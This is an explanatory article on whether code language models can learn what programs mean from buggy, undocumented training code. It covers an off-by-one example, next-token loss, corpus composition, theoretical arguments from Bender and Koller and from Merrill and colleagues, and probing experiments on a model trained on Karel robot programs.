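# Can models learn what programs mean from large bodies of buggy, undocumented source code?

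## What a program means and what a model sees when it reads code

A code language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in text that includes a large amount of source code. A token is a short chunk of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Chat assistants and coding agents start out as these models. The code they learn from comes mostly from public repositories, the online project folders where programmers keep their work. Many of the files contain mistakes, and many have no explanation of what they are for. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn from such code what programs do, rather than just what they look like, and about how much the mistakes distort what it learns.

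### One function with an off-by-one error

Here is a short function in the language Python:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total = total + i
    return total
```

The function `sum_to(n)` is meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to n, so `sum_to(4)` should return 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. It returns 6 because the loop uses Python's `range(1, n)`, which starts at 1 and stops just before n, so the last number is never added. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Changing the range to `range(1, n + 1)` fixes it.

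The text of the function, taken alone, is its form. What the function does when it runs is its program semantics, and the rules of Python settle that completely. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, use a standard definition from the theory of programming languages. A program state is the values of all variables, and the point reached, at one moment of execution. An execution trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through on a given input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. For the input 4, the trace is short enough to write out:

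| Point reached | `i` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | none | 0 |
| after one pass | 1 | 1 |
| after two passes | 2 | 3 |
| after three passes | 3 | 6 |
| return | 3 | 6 |

Intended behaviour is what the author or user wanted, and nobody can recover it just by running the function. A bug is a place where a program's actual behaviour departs from its intended behaviour, so finding one takes some knowledge of the intention. Another programmer who wanted the sum of the positive whole numbers below n could have written the same five lines, and for that programmer they would contain no bug. The only clue to the intention here is the name `sum_to`, a fairly weak one. Some bugs need less guesswork, such as crashes, because almost nobody wants a program to crash.

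If this function ends up in a training corpus, it is good evidence about how Python behaves, because Python runs faulty code by the same rules as sound code. If the file also records that `sum_to(4)` printed 6, that record is true and agrees with every other true record of how `range` treats its upper limit. But the function is misleading evidence about what people mean by "sum to n", because it pairs the name with the wrong loop. A model that learns this pairing becomes more likely to write `range(1, n)` when a user asks for the sum up to n.

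Even the evidence about the language holds for only one version of it. `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3, so a corpus that mixes the two contains records that contradict one another, though each is correct for its own version. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and generated code, gives the example of programs that call `urllib2`, a module that Python 3 removed. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an open recipe for preparing training data, avoids the conflict by dropping Python 2 code.

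Comments and assertions are a different matter, because they can be false about behaviour itself. An assertion is a line of code stating that two expressions have the same value. Programmers use assertions in tests, and when the values differ, the test fails. A model in pretraining usually receives the text of the assertion without the result of running it, so a failing assertion looks just like a passing one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify tests by running each on a faulty version of some code and on the corrected version. Their four categories fit the example neatly:

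| Assertion | On the buggy function | On the fixed function | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_to(4) == 6` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `sum_to(4) == 10` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `sum_to(0) == 0` | passes | passes | weak |
| `sum_to(4) == 9` | fails | fails | invalid |

The assertion with 6 matches what the buggy function returns but not what it was meant to return. The one with 10 matches only the intended result, and the one with 9 matches neither. Comments vary in the same way. The comment "returns the sum from 1 to n" above the buggy loop states the intent correctly but misdescribes the code, while a comment saying that `range` includes its upper limit is false about Python.

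Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in 145 proposed changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the faulty behavior, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The procedure favored tests that enforced the fault, because the model revised each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty code, but existing test generators work in much the same way. If developers merge such tests without reading them, later models may train on them.

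### Next-token prediction

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. The loss for one token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0 bits. The average loss over a whole text is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average.

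This loss measures how well a model predicts the corpus, whether or not the code in it is correct. Suppose that in 70% of the functions called `sum_to` in a corpus, `range(1, n` continues with `+ 1`, and in the other 30% it continues with the closing bracket, which is the bug. If nothing earlier in the text separates the two groups, the lowest possible average loss at that spot is 0.88 bits, and a model reaches it by assigning exactly 70% and 30%. A model that put 99% on the correct version would average about 2 bits, because its loss on each buggy file would be 6.6 bits. Training therefore penalises excess confidence in the correct program wherever the corpus is divided. It also favours any model that picks up on signs of careless authorship earlier in the file, since those signs make the bug easier to predict.

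Temperature, *T*, is a setting that affects only text generation. The lower it is, the more sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With the numbers above, the model writes the bug 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near zero. If the buggy loop had been the majority version, lowering the temperature towards zero would have made the bug nearly certain.

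AI companies track this loss closely, partly on code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the average loss on a held-out sample of the company's own codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. OpenAI does not give the base of the logarithm, so these figures can be compared with one another but not with the figures in bits above. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

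So prediction of code is improving quickly, but it is hard to tell from an average which tokens improved. Some can be predicted from indentation or naming habits, while others, such as the expected value in a test, may be hard to predict without working out what the program does. OpenAI also points out that nobody knows the floor, the unpredictability in the data that no model can remove. For code, the floor presumably includes arbitrary names, as well as bugs that nothing in the preceding text hints at.

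Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as programming questions with good answers. Developers of large models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists writing code among the skills this later stage teaches, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A finished assistant's skill with code is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of what next-token prediction on raw files can achieve.

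### What a code corpus contains

A corpus of bare programs would contain only form. Real corpora also contain other material, and some of it is helpful for learning what programs mean because it records what happened when somebody ran the code.

Tests pair a function call with its expected result. Manuals and forum posts reproduce interactive sessions, in which a programmer typed an expression and the interpreter printed the result on the next line. Notebooks, a document format popular in data science, store printed output beneath the code that produced it, though curators can remove the output before training. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes a corpus with 14 billion tokens of notebooks from GitHub and 3 billion more from other collections. This material provides limited grounding, which is a link between text and something outside it, such as the result of running a program. A model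 still receives only text, but running a program determined part of that text.

Bug reports and questions on sites such as Stack Overflow are better evidence of intention, because people often describe both what a program did and what they expected it to do. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) collected 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site. It also collected 590.7 million GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed changes, with their discussion) and kept the 108.1 million that had drawn some activity.

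Commit histories show code before and after a change, with a short message from the programmer. *Seed-Coder* (2025) turned 74 million commits into about 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each sample gives the commit message and some context from the project, including its README (the introductory file) and up to five relevant files, and the model has to predict the changes. A commit labelled "fix off-by-one in sum_to" would supply the bug, the fix and the reason for it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) does something similar with about 10 million pull requests, or 68.6 billion tokens.

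Some explanations in a modern corpus were not written by the code's authors. The 10.6-trillion-token corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes derived datasets that add summaries, tests, commit messages and task descriptions to raw code. A summary made this way describes a purpose inferred from the code, so a summary of the buggy `sum_to` could easily describe either version.

The order of files matters too. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* puts the README first, then the code files, each near the files it imports. The model can then see some of the surrounding project when it reads a function.

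Curators filter for quality, but mostly by signs that have little to do with correctness. The basic filters in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) remove, for example, files of more than 100,000 lines and files full of encoded data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled only repositories with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), then used small models to screen out uninformative files. A popular, tidy repository can still contain our `sum_to`. Checking that function automatically would require a statement of what its author wanted, which often doesn't exist.

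*Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) measured how often comments appear in 604,000 functions of more than three lines, taken from 49 of the most popular projects on GitHub. The share with at least one comment in the code was 32% in C++, 29% in TypeScript and Python, 24% in Rust and 17% in Java. Counting docstrings (descriptions attached to a function as a whole) as well raises the share to 54% in Python and 38% in Java. Python functions without comments averaged 12 lines, and those with several averaged 34, so the functions that go unexplained tend to be short and simple.

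These are mature projects with code review, and ordinary public code may well be worse documented. The numbers are similar for public NASA repositories, though, where *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) found docstrings on 40% of 2.58 million functions, with Python at 52% and C++ at 27%. Oxenhorn, Mor and colleagues surveyed 367 developers for *The Paradox of Function Header Comments* (2024). Most thought such comments were worth the time, but many often did not write them. Some believed that code should be clear without comments, and others worried that the comments would go out of date.

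AI-generated code may be changing these shares. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that AI-generated files contain proportionally more comments than matched human-written files. However, the study identified AI-generated code partly through comments that mention an AI tool, which could bias the sample towards files with comments. Comment counts also don't show how much a model gains from comments.

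### Three strengths of "understanding"

The claim that a model understands code can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the model can predict what a program does. In an output prediction task, the model must give a program's return value for a given input without running the program. The buggy function is a better test than a correct one because it returns 6, while its name suggests 10. A model that outputs 10 has matched the intended behaviour instead of the code's semantics. An output of 6 is more encouraging, but the model could have memorised it if the same function and its result were in the training data.

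A stronger claim is that the model represents the program's state internally. Correct outputs alone do not establish this, since a model might get them from surface patterns. If the claim is true, then while the model works through `sum_to(4)`, something in its activations should correspond to `total` being 3 after two passes of the loop. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from those activations. Jin and Rinard found evidence of such states in a model they had trained only to predict the next token of text about simple artificial programs.

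Reliably judging whether a program does what was wanted is the most demanding of the three. It takes an accurate idea of the program's behaviour and a standard to compare it with, which might come from a comment, a test or the user's request. For an undocumented function, the standard has to come largely from the name and from what other programmers usually mean by similar code, and a model's only source for that may be the same corpus that contains the bugs. A model might also flag `range(1, n)` inside `sum_to` as unusual without tracing a single step, so spotting bugs does not prove that it can follow execution.

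## Arguments and proofs about learning meaning from code alone

### The Java thought experiment

In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Most of the paper is about human language, but one thought experiment concerns code, whose "meaning" is much easier to agree on. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. For a Java program, that something is the function from inputs to outputs that the program computes when it runs.

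Suppose someone trains a language model, of any type and for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java on GitHub. The model receives only the code, without a compiler, compiled versions, or sample inputs or outputs. The experimenter then gives it a program to execute and expects the correct output.

Bender and Koller call this test "ridiculous" and use its unfairness to make their argument. Anyone who knows the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it, but the form of Java programs, they argue, contains no information about how to do that. Adding more files would not help, since the thought experiment already allows any number of them.

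Two interpreters could run the same corpus, one treating `+` as addition and the other as multiplication. Every file is equally well formed under both, and if no file records a result, no file contradicts either interpreter.

Programmers write code for a purpose, and that purpose affects what they write. The function `sum_to` sets `total` to 0 before it starts using `+`, whereas a function that computes a product starts at 1 and uses `*`. If `+` multiplied, `sum_to` and a great many other functions would return 0 for every input, and people would be unlikely to keep writing such functions. So the corpus does favour an interpreter in which `+` adds, at least for a learner that assumes code usually has a purpose. The two sides disagree in large part about whether that assumption goes beyond form.

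### Unit tests as a foothold

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs. They accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but replied that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them, and that such a learner has partial grounding in addition to form.

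Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, doubts that the learner needs much special machinery to learn from assertions. (The title refers to Bender and Koller's other thought experiment, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two people from their messages alone.) Assertions are easy to recognise in text, and in published code they nearly always hold. Predicting what comes after `assertEquals(f(x), ` usually amounts to evaluating `f` on `x`. Next-token prediction therefore already includes this task, and nobody has to tell the model that tests are special.

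Java is a slightly awkward example because its main testing library, by convention, puts the expected value first, as in `assertEquals(10, sumTo(4))`. A model reading left to right then sees the expected value before the call. Python's `assert sum_to(4) == 10` puts the call first, as the argument requires.

Michael also points to clues outside tests. Programmers almost always index an array with a whole number that falls within the array's bounds when the program runs. This regularity constrains the values of many expressions, and a model that learns enough such constraints might reconstruct integer arithmetic.

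The disagreement is then about how much meaning a learner can build from text plus a little information about what a few words refer to. Michael imagines an octopus that knows, from text alone, where every colour word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, but not what "light" or "warm" refer to. When it comes ashore and someone shows it examples of those few words, it can immediately pick out lavender. Michael concludes that it learned "lavender" partly underwater. A learner of code can need even less of this extra information, because the value of `sum_to(4)` is itself text.

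Michael also raises a problem for his own position. Programmers choose which cases to test, and if they choose systematically, a learner may be unable to distinguish their habits from the rules of the language. In Java, for example, the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. If tests used only small numbers, they would all be consistent with `+` being ordinary addition. A programmer who suspected otherwise could run a test with large numbers, but a model cannot run code during pretraining.

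Others reject the premise that meaning must depend on something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a term's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other terms. For example, people know what a postage stamp is through its connections with payment, letters and delivery, and would still recognise one made of glass. They note that models trained on text recover much of the geometry of colour space, and that a few grounded examples are enough to align a model's structure with the real one. On this view, the relation of `+` to `0`, `*` and `-` is part of what `+` means. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, find it far from obvious that foundation models could ever understand natural language, but know of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

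Bender and Koller's position is hard to refute with evidence about human language. They considered systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences. They allowed that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their claim about arithmetic was easier to refute. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the text "Three plus five equals", got nonsense back, and suggested that no pure language model could do such sums. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites later work in which small models learned addition, and attributes the failed prediction to neglect of inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. Results on the Java test could similarly count against their position,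 since a model's output is either right or wrong.

### What the assertion theorems prove

In 2021, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues formalized the dispute about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They asked whether an unlimited supply of assertions contains enough information to recover what expressions mean.

Their learner does not have to read a corpus. It has an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that can compare any two expressions in any context. A context κ is the text before and after an expression, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in that context. The oracle is the function

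ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

In the context of ordinary arithmetic, ℵ(`2+2`, `4`) is 1 and ℵ(`2+2`, `5`) is 0. Querying ℵ gives a learner more than any corpus could, because the learner chooses the questions and every answer is true.

The learner must pass a two-stage test to count as having recovered the semantics. First, a program μ, which may query the oracle, turns each expression into a representation. Then a program δ, which cannot query the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if one pair of programs μ and δ does this without error for every language in the class, every context, and every pair of expressions valid in that context. Merrill and colleagues imagine μ(e) as a language model's internal representation of an expression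 e.

The positive theorem covers strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. For example, `2+6` is 8 everywhere. The variable `x` violates this condition because its value is 2 after `x = 2` and 3 after `x = 3`.

The proof gives a procedure for μ. The procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle about each, and stops at the first string with the same value as the target expression. The representation is that string's position in the list. In a language of digits and `+`, for example, the list could run from `0` to `9`, then `+`, then all two-character strings. The first match for both `2+6` and `4+4` is `8`, in ninth place, so both receive the representation 9. The first match for `3+4` is `7`, in eighth place, so its representation is 8. The program δ only has to check whether two positions are equal.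 The search always ends because the target itself is in the list. Strong transparency guarantees that two expressions that match in one context match in all.

This proves that a solution exists, but it takes too many queries to be practical. The expression `99+1` takes 254 queries and `999999+1` takes about 3.7 million. The theorem also excludes almost all real code, because strong transparency rules out even local variables whose values change, such as `total` in `sum_to(4)`, which takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6.

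For languages without strong transparency, Merrill and colleagues constructed a class on which every learner must fail. The programs are ordinary Python except for one constant, `M`, whose value the text never gives. In essence they look like this, with any whole number in place of 5:

```python
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

Here n is the number in the program. Each language in the class fixes `M` at some value m, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner must be able to tell whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`, which depends only on whether n is less than m.

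Suppose the true language is the one in which m is infinite. The learner may query the oracle as often as it likes, but it has to stop at some point and produce a representation. Say it compares `leq()` with `True` at n = 3, 10 and 50. All three answers are yes. Now consider the language in which m is 51:

| n | `leq()` when m is infinite | `leq()` when m is 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
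| 10 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 51 | True | False |
| 1,000 | True | False |

The three queries have the same answers in both languages, so μ produces the same representations in both. For n = 51, δ therefore receives identical inputs and must return the same answer in both languages, which is wrong in one of them. Choosing different queries would not help, because for any finite set of queries, an adversary can set m to one more than the largest n in that set.

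### How far the impossibility proof reaches

Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions in code do not provide enough signal to emulate semantics fully. But in their construction, the only thing the learner cannot work out is one number, m, which appears nowhere in the text. The learner may know everything about Python, including how functions, comparisons and `print` work, and so may already have what Bender and Koller said the model would lack. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key and point out that anyone who knows it can run every program in the language.

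A learner given a real computer instead of the oracle would still fail on this class if it could run only finitely many programs from the class before settling on its representations. Running the program with n = 3, 10 and 50 prints `True` three times, which is exactly what the assertions revealed, and the adversary again sets m to 51. The learner would succeed if it could run something outside the class, such as a program that prints `M`. It would also succeed if it could wait to see which n it faced and then run that one program, but a single assertion query at that moment would do just as well. The learner fails because it has finite evidence about an infinite range of cases, which is a problem for anyone who learns from experience. The theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that what's missing is grounding.

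The problem also quickly becomes easier if the learner doesn't have to be perfect. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, binary search finds everything the learner needs in a number of queries proportional to log n. For n up to a million, 20 queries are enough. A model can't choose its queries when it learns from a corpus, but after 1,000 truthful examples with n drawn at random from a fixed range, the interval that might contain the bound averages about 0.2% of that range. Merrill and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their definition as an open question.

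The proof also doesn't rule out learning that succeeds eventually. A learner can assume there is no bound until an example contradicts this, and from then on use the smallest n that has given `False` as its guess. It can err only by expecting `True` where the answer is `False`, and every such error lowers its guess. Since the guess never drops below the real m, the learner makes a finite number of mistakes over an endless stream of examples, in every language of the class, though it never finds out whether it has made the last one. Guerzhoy makes the related point that the octopus faces a practically infinite number of theories, but can settle on the simplest one that fits if it prefers simple theories.

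That simple learner depends on truthful examples. One false record of `False` at n = 10 would permanently keep its bound at 10 or below, even in the language with no bound. An always-truthful oracle makes learning easier, so assuming one strengthens the impossibility theorem and weakens the positive theorem. In real code, the false records are the assertions that fail, such as `sum_to(4) == 10` next to the faulty loop. A learner that allows for false records needs repeated examples, and repetition helps only if the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

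Java's integer limit is a fair real-world counterpart to `M`. A model trained only on small sums cannot learn where addition overflows. But a real corpus also includes manuals that state the limit and programs that refer to it by name, and the assertion oracle represents neither. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that text may carry other kinds of information and suggest modelling them as additional oracles.

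They expect human language to be harder than code, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that text-based systems learn impoverished representations of meaning in natural communication because they lack the context in which people speak, but it does not rule out learning what can be derived from an utterance alone. The behaviour of a self-contained program is close to this exception, since the program's text and input determine it, while the author's intention is closer to the kind of meaning that requires missing context. If these results apply to code at all, they probably limit what models can learn about intended behaviour more than what they can learn about program semantics.

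### What a perfect predictor would know

A different argument starts from the training objective. If the text of a corpus depends on meaning, a model that predicted the text perfectly would have to reflect that meaning in its probabilities. For example, if a test containing `assert sum_to(4) == ` passes and the function is new to the model, the next token depends on what the function returns. A model that always put its full probability on the right token in such cases would in effect be executing programs.

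Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that, under assumptions about how authors choose what to write, the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. Their simplest theorem assumes that authors pick at random, with equal chances, from the sentences they believe to be true. Under this assumption, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

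A small case shows why. John has 0, 1 or 2 cats, each with probability 1/3. An author can write A, "John has at least one cat", or B, "John has at least two cats", or end the text. The author writes only true sentences and picks each available option with equal probability, so there is one option if John has no cats, two if he has one cat and three if he has two. B is possible only with two cats, so p(BA) and p(BB) are both 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. They are equal, and B entails A. In the other direction, p(AB) is also 1/27, but the author can write A twice with either one or two cats, so p(AA) is 13/108, more than three times as large, and A does not entail B. Someone who knew only how often these texts occurred could work out the entailment.

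People don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues extended the proof to writers who try to be informative and brief. The condition then becomes p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$), where $ marks the end of a text. They also proved that an ideal model encodes any semantic relation, as long as some text's probability distinguishes each possible meaning from its rivals. That proof gives no method for extracting the relation, and a computable method may not exist. This work assumes that people prefer to write true sentences, just as the work on code assumes that programmers prefer to write assertions that pass.

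These results concern an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text someone would need to apply their condition by counting sentences in a corpus. For four-word sentences, the estimate is about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences, it is 10^17, about ten million times as much. A model that generalises should need less text than counting does. In a toy language of seven utterances and three possible worlds, a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two separated entailed pairs from the rest better than raw counts did.

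They doubted, though, that training on natural text would produce the right probabilities. The condition includes p(yy), the probability that an author writes the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do that, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly while barely increasing its average loss.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar test on real language models and found that the prediction was partly wrong. The test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from the theory. The paper traces this to the theory's assumption that writers avoid redundancy, when people repeat themselves more than the theory allowed. The result is encouraging for code because it shows that real models pick up some meaning from patterns of co-occurrence. But a proof about what models must pick up depends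 on an accurate account of why people write what they write, and an account that assumes programmers write correct code would also be inaccurate.

### How much training rewards execution

Even if a model must understand semantics to predict code perfectly, training won't necessarily teach it semantics. No model reaches the lowest possible loss, and training to reduce average loss tends to make the large, easy reductions before the small, hard ones.

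A model's incentive to learn to execute code can be estimated from how much doing so would reduce its loss. Suppose the next token is a digit that can be determined only by running the program. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of log₂(10) = 3.32 bits on that token, while a model that works out the answer has a loss of almost zero. If such tokens make up 1 in 10,000, the gain over the whole corpus is 3.32 / 10,000, or about 0.00033 bits per token. On code with an average loss of 1 bit per token, that is an improvement of 0.033%. Better guesses about indentation or variable names could easily reduce the loss by more.

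The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the true incentive could be larger or smaller. A good guesser's loss is usually below 3.32 bits, because digits in tests are not evenly distributed (0 and 1 are common). A model can also take shortcuts, such as completing `sum_to(4) == ` with 10 based on the function's name. This gives the same answer as execution when the code is correct and well named, so the loss does not distinguish between them. It does distinguish between them on the faulty version, if the file records the real output. Buggy code with truthful results is therefore some of the best material for rewarding a model that follows the code instead of the name, though any test that gives the intended 10 beside the faulty loop rewards following the name.

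Knowing a program's state helps a model predict much more than the expected values in tests. It also helps predict whether the next line will check for an empty list, or which index it will use. Each improvement may be small, but they occur in ordinary code, and a single mechanism for tracking values could produce all of them. Even if executing the code helps predict only 1 token in 10,000, a trillion tokens of code contain 100 million such tokens, so a model with spare capacity would probably learn to do it.

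A low loss is also weak evidence of how a model makes its predictions. Guerzhoy notes that Copernicus's first models of the planets predicted their positions less well than the best Earth-centred models, which had accumulated many small corrections called epicycles. A learner that minimised only its current prediction error would have kept the epicycles. A network that has learned thousands of useful shortcuts about code could likewise keep them, because switching to a general method of tracking execution might not reduce its error until the method was nearly complete.

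Which of these pressures is stronger depends on the network, the training procedure and the mix of data, so the arithmetic cannot determine it. Jin and Rinard's small model showed signs of representing internal program states, which is evidence that next-token training can produce such representations in a simple artificial language. Developers can also change the incentive directly by adding execution traces to the training text, so that tokens that depend on execution are no longer rare.

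## Small models trained from scratch on artificial programs

Experiments can help answer whether next-token training leads a model to track program execution. The cleanest ones use small models trained only on programs in an invented or simplified language. Because the researchers generate the programs, they know everything in the corpus and can compute the true program state after every step. They can also check whether an answer appeared in training, which is very hard to do for a model trained on GitHub. Small models are also easy to save and test at many points during training, so researchers can see when an ability develops.

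### A robot on a grid

In a study first circulated in 2023, Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their grids are 8 by 8 squares, some containing obstacles and others containing markers that the robot can pick up or put down. They kept five operations: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They removed loops and conditionals, so a program is a list of operations that run in order.

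The training set contains 500,000 randomly sampled programs of 6 to 10 operations. Each training example shows five random starting grids, each paired with the final grid the program produces from it, followed by the program itself. The grids are written as text, with one token per square, and the text never shows a grid partway through a run.

They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on this corpus. It had 350 million parameters with random starting values. They trained it only to predict the next token, over 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the corpus. In each test, they gave the model five new input-output pairs and had it write a program, always taking the most likely next operation. A program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into their outputs. After training, the model wrote correct programs in 92.4% of 10,000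 tests.

Many of the programs in these tests were probably in the training corpus. Only 5^6 = 15,625 programs of six operations exist, and the corpus is large enough to contain nearly all of them. But the grids were random, so the model still had to find a program that fitted grids it had never seen.

The ability developed in three phases. In the first half of training, the model's output was highly repetitive, and only about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` operations in a row regardless of the grids it was given. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same and accuracy rose to over 90%. Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

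Perplexity on the test programs fell at about the same rate in the last two phases, so perplexity alone would not have shown that the model had begun to write working programs. This is an example of how little can be learned from average loss about what a model has learned to do.

### Reading the robot's state from the activations

A model could perhaps write correct programs without tracking the robot's state. To test whether their model tracked it, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations at each step as it wrote a program, averaged them across layers, and ran the unfinished program to get the robot's true state. They then trained probes on the activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle.

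They used a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, and two small neural networks, with one and two hidden layers. Each probe reads the activations just before the model writes an operation and has to give the state just after it, which makes the task harder than it sounds. Accuracy, averaged over the three features, was 63.2% for the linear probe, 79.1% with one hidden layer and 82.3% with two. For the state one operation earlier, accuracy was 64.4%, 83.6% and 85.6%.

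The corpus contains no program shorter than six operations, so it never shows the result of stopping after one to five. The largest probe still got the direction right in 87% to 89% of those cases, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised where programs end up. The probe's accuracy on position fell steadily, from 93% after one operation to 75% after five, as expected if small errors accumulate from step to step.

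Alternatively, the model may have worked backwards from the final grids. Jin and Rinard tested this by replacing the five outputs with empty grids and giving the model a program instead of letting it write one. For the state one operation back, accuracy was still 60.5%, 79.8% and 82.5%, so the activations contained most of the same information even without the outputs.

There is weaker evidence that the model also represents states the program has not yet reached. A baseline that is given the exact current state and predicts no change is right 83.9% of the time one step ahead and 75.6% two steps ahead. The largest probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, so it beat the baseline only at two steps, by 1.7 points. The smaller probes never beat it. The comparison is a bit unfair to the probes, since they also had to estimate the current state.

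### How much of the work the probe does

A probe is itself a trained model, so even if the activations contained only a copy of the input grids and the operations so far, a capable enough probe could learn to run the program itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work on probes, notes that an expressive enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the same warning about probes with unlimited flexibility. This makes the 82.3% from the largest probe harder to interpret than the 63.2% from the linear one.

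The usual safeguard comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A researcher trains a second probe on random labels, which it can fit only by learning arbitrary patterns itself. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the true labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate on the true labels, while control probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate.

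Random labels do not help with Jin and Rinard's problem, though, because no rule connects them to the program and so no probe could learn to compute them from it. A useful control needs labels that can be computed from the program by a rule that would not have helped the model during training.

So they kept the activations and changed what the operations mean. One version swaps left and right. The other reassigns all five operations, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left, `turnLeft` turns it right, and the two marker operations also become turns. Take a robot that faces north and runs `turnRight`, then `move`, with no obstacles:

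| Meaning of the operations | After `turnRight` | After `move` |
|---|---|---|
| original | same square, facing east | one square east, facing east |
| left and right swapped | same square, facing west | one square west, facing west |
| all reassigned | one square north, facing north | one square north, facing west |

Jin and Rinard then trained new probes to predict these altered states from the original activations. If the activations contain only the text, a probe should learn the altered rules about as easily as the real ones. If they contain the robot's real state, the altered states should be harder to extract. These are the accuracies for the current state, in percent:

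| Probe | Original | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, which supports the claim that the activations are aligned with the real semantics. But only the size of the drop is evidence about the model, because the largest probe still reached 76.1% under rules that played no part in the model's training, compared with 82.3% under the real ones. For this probe, the drop was 6.2 points for the full reassignment and 1.7 for the swap. For the state two operations back, the drops were 2.3 and 1.4 points.

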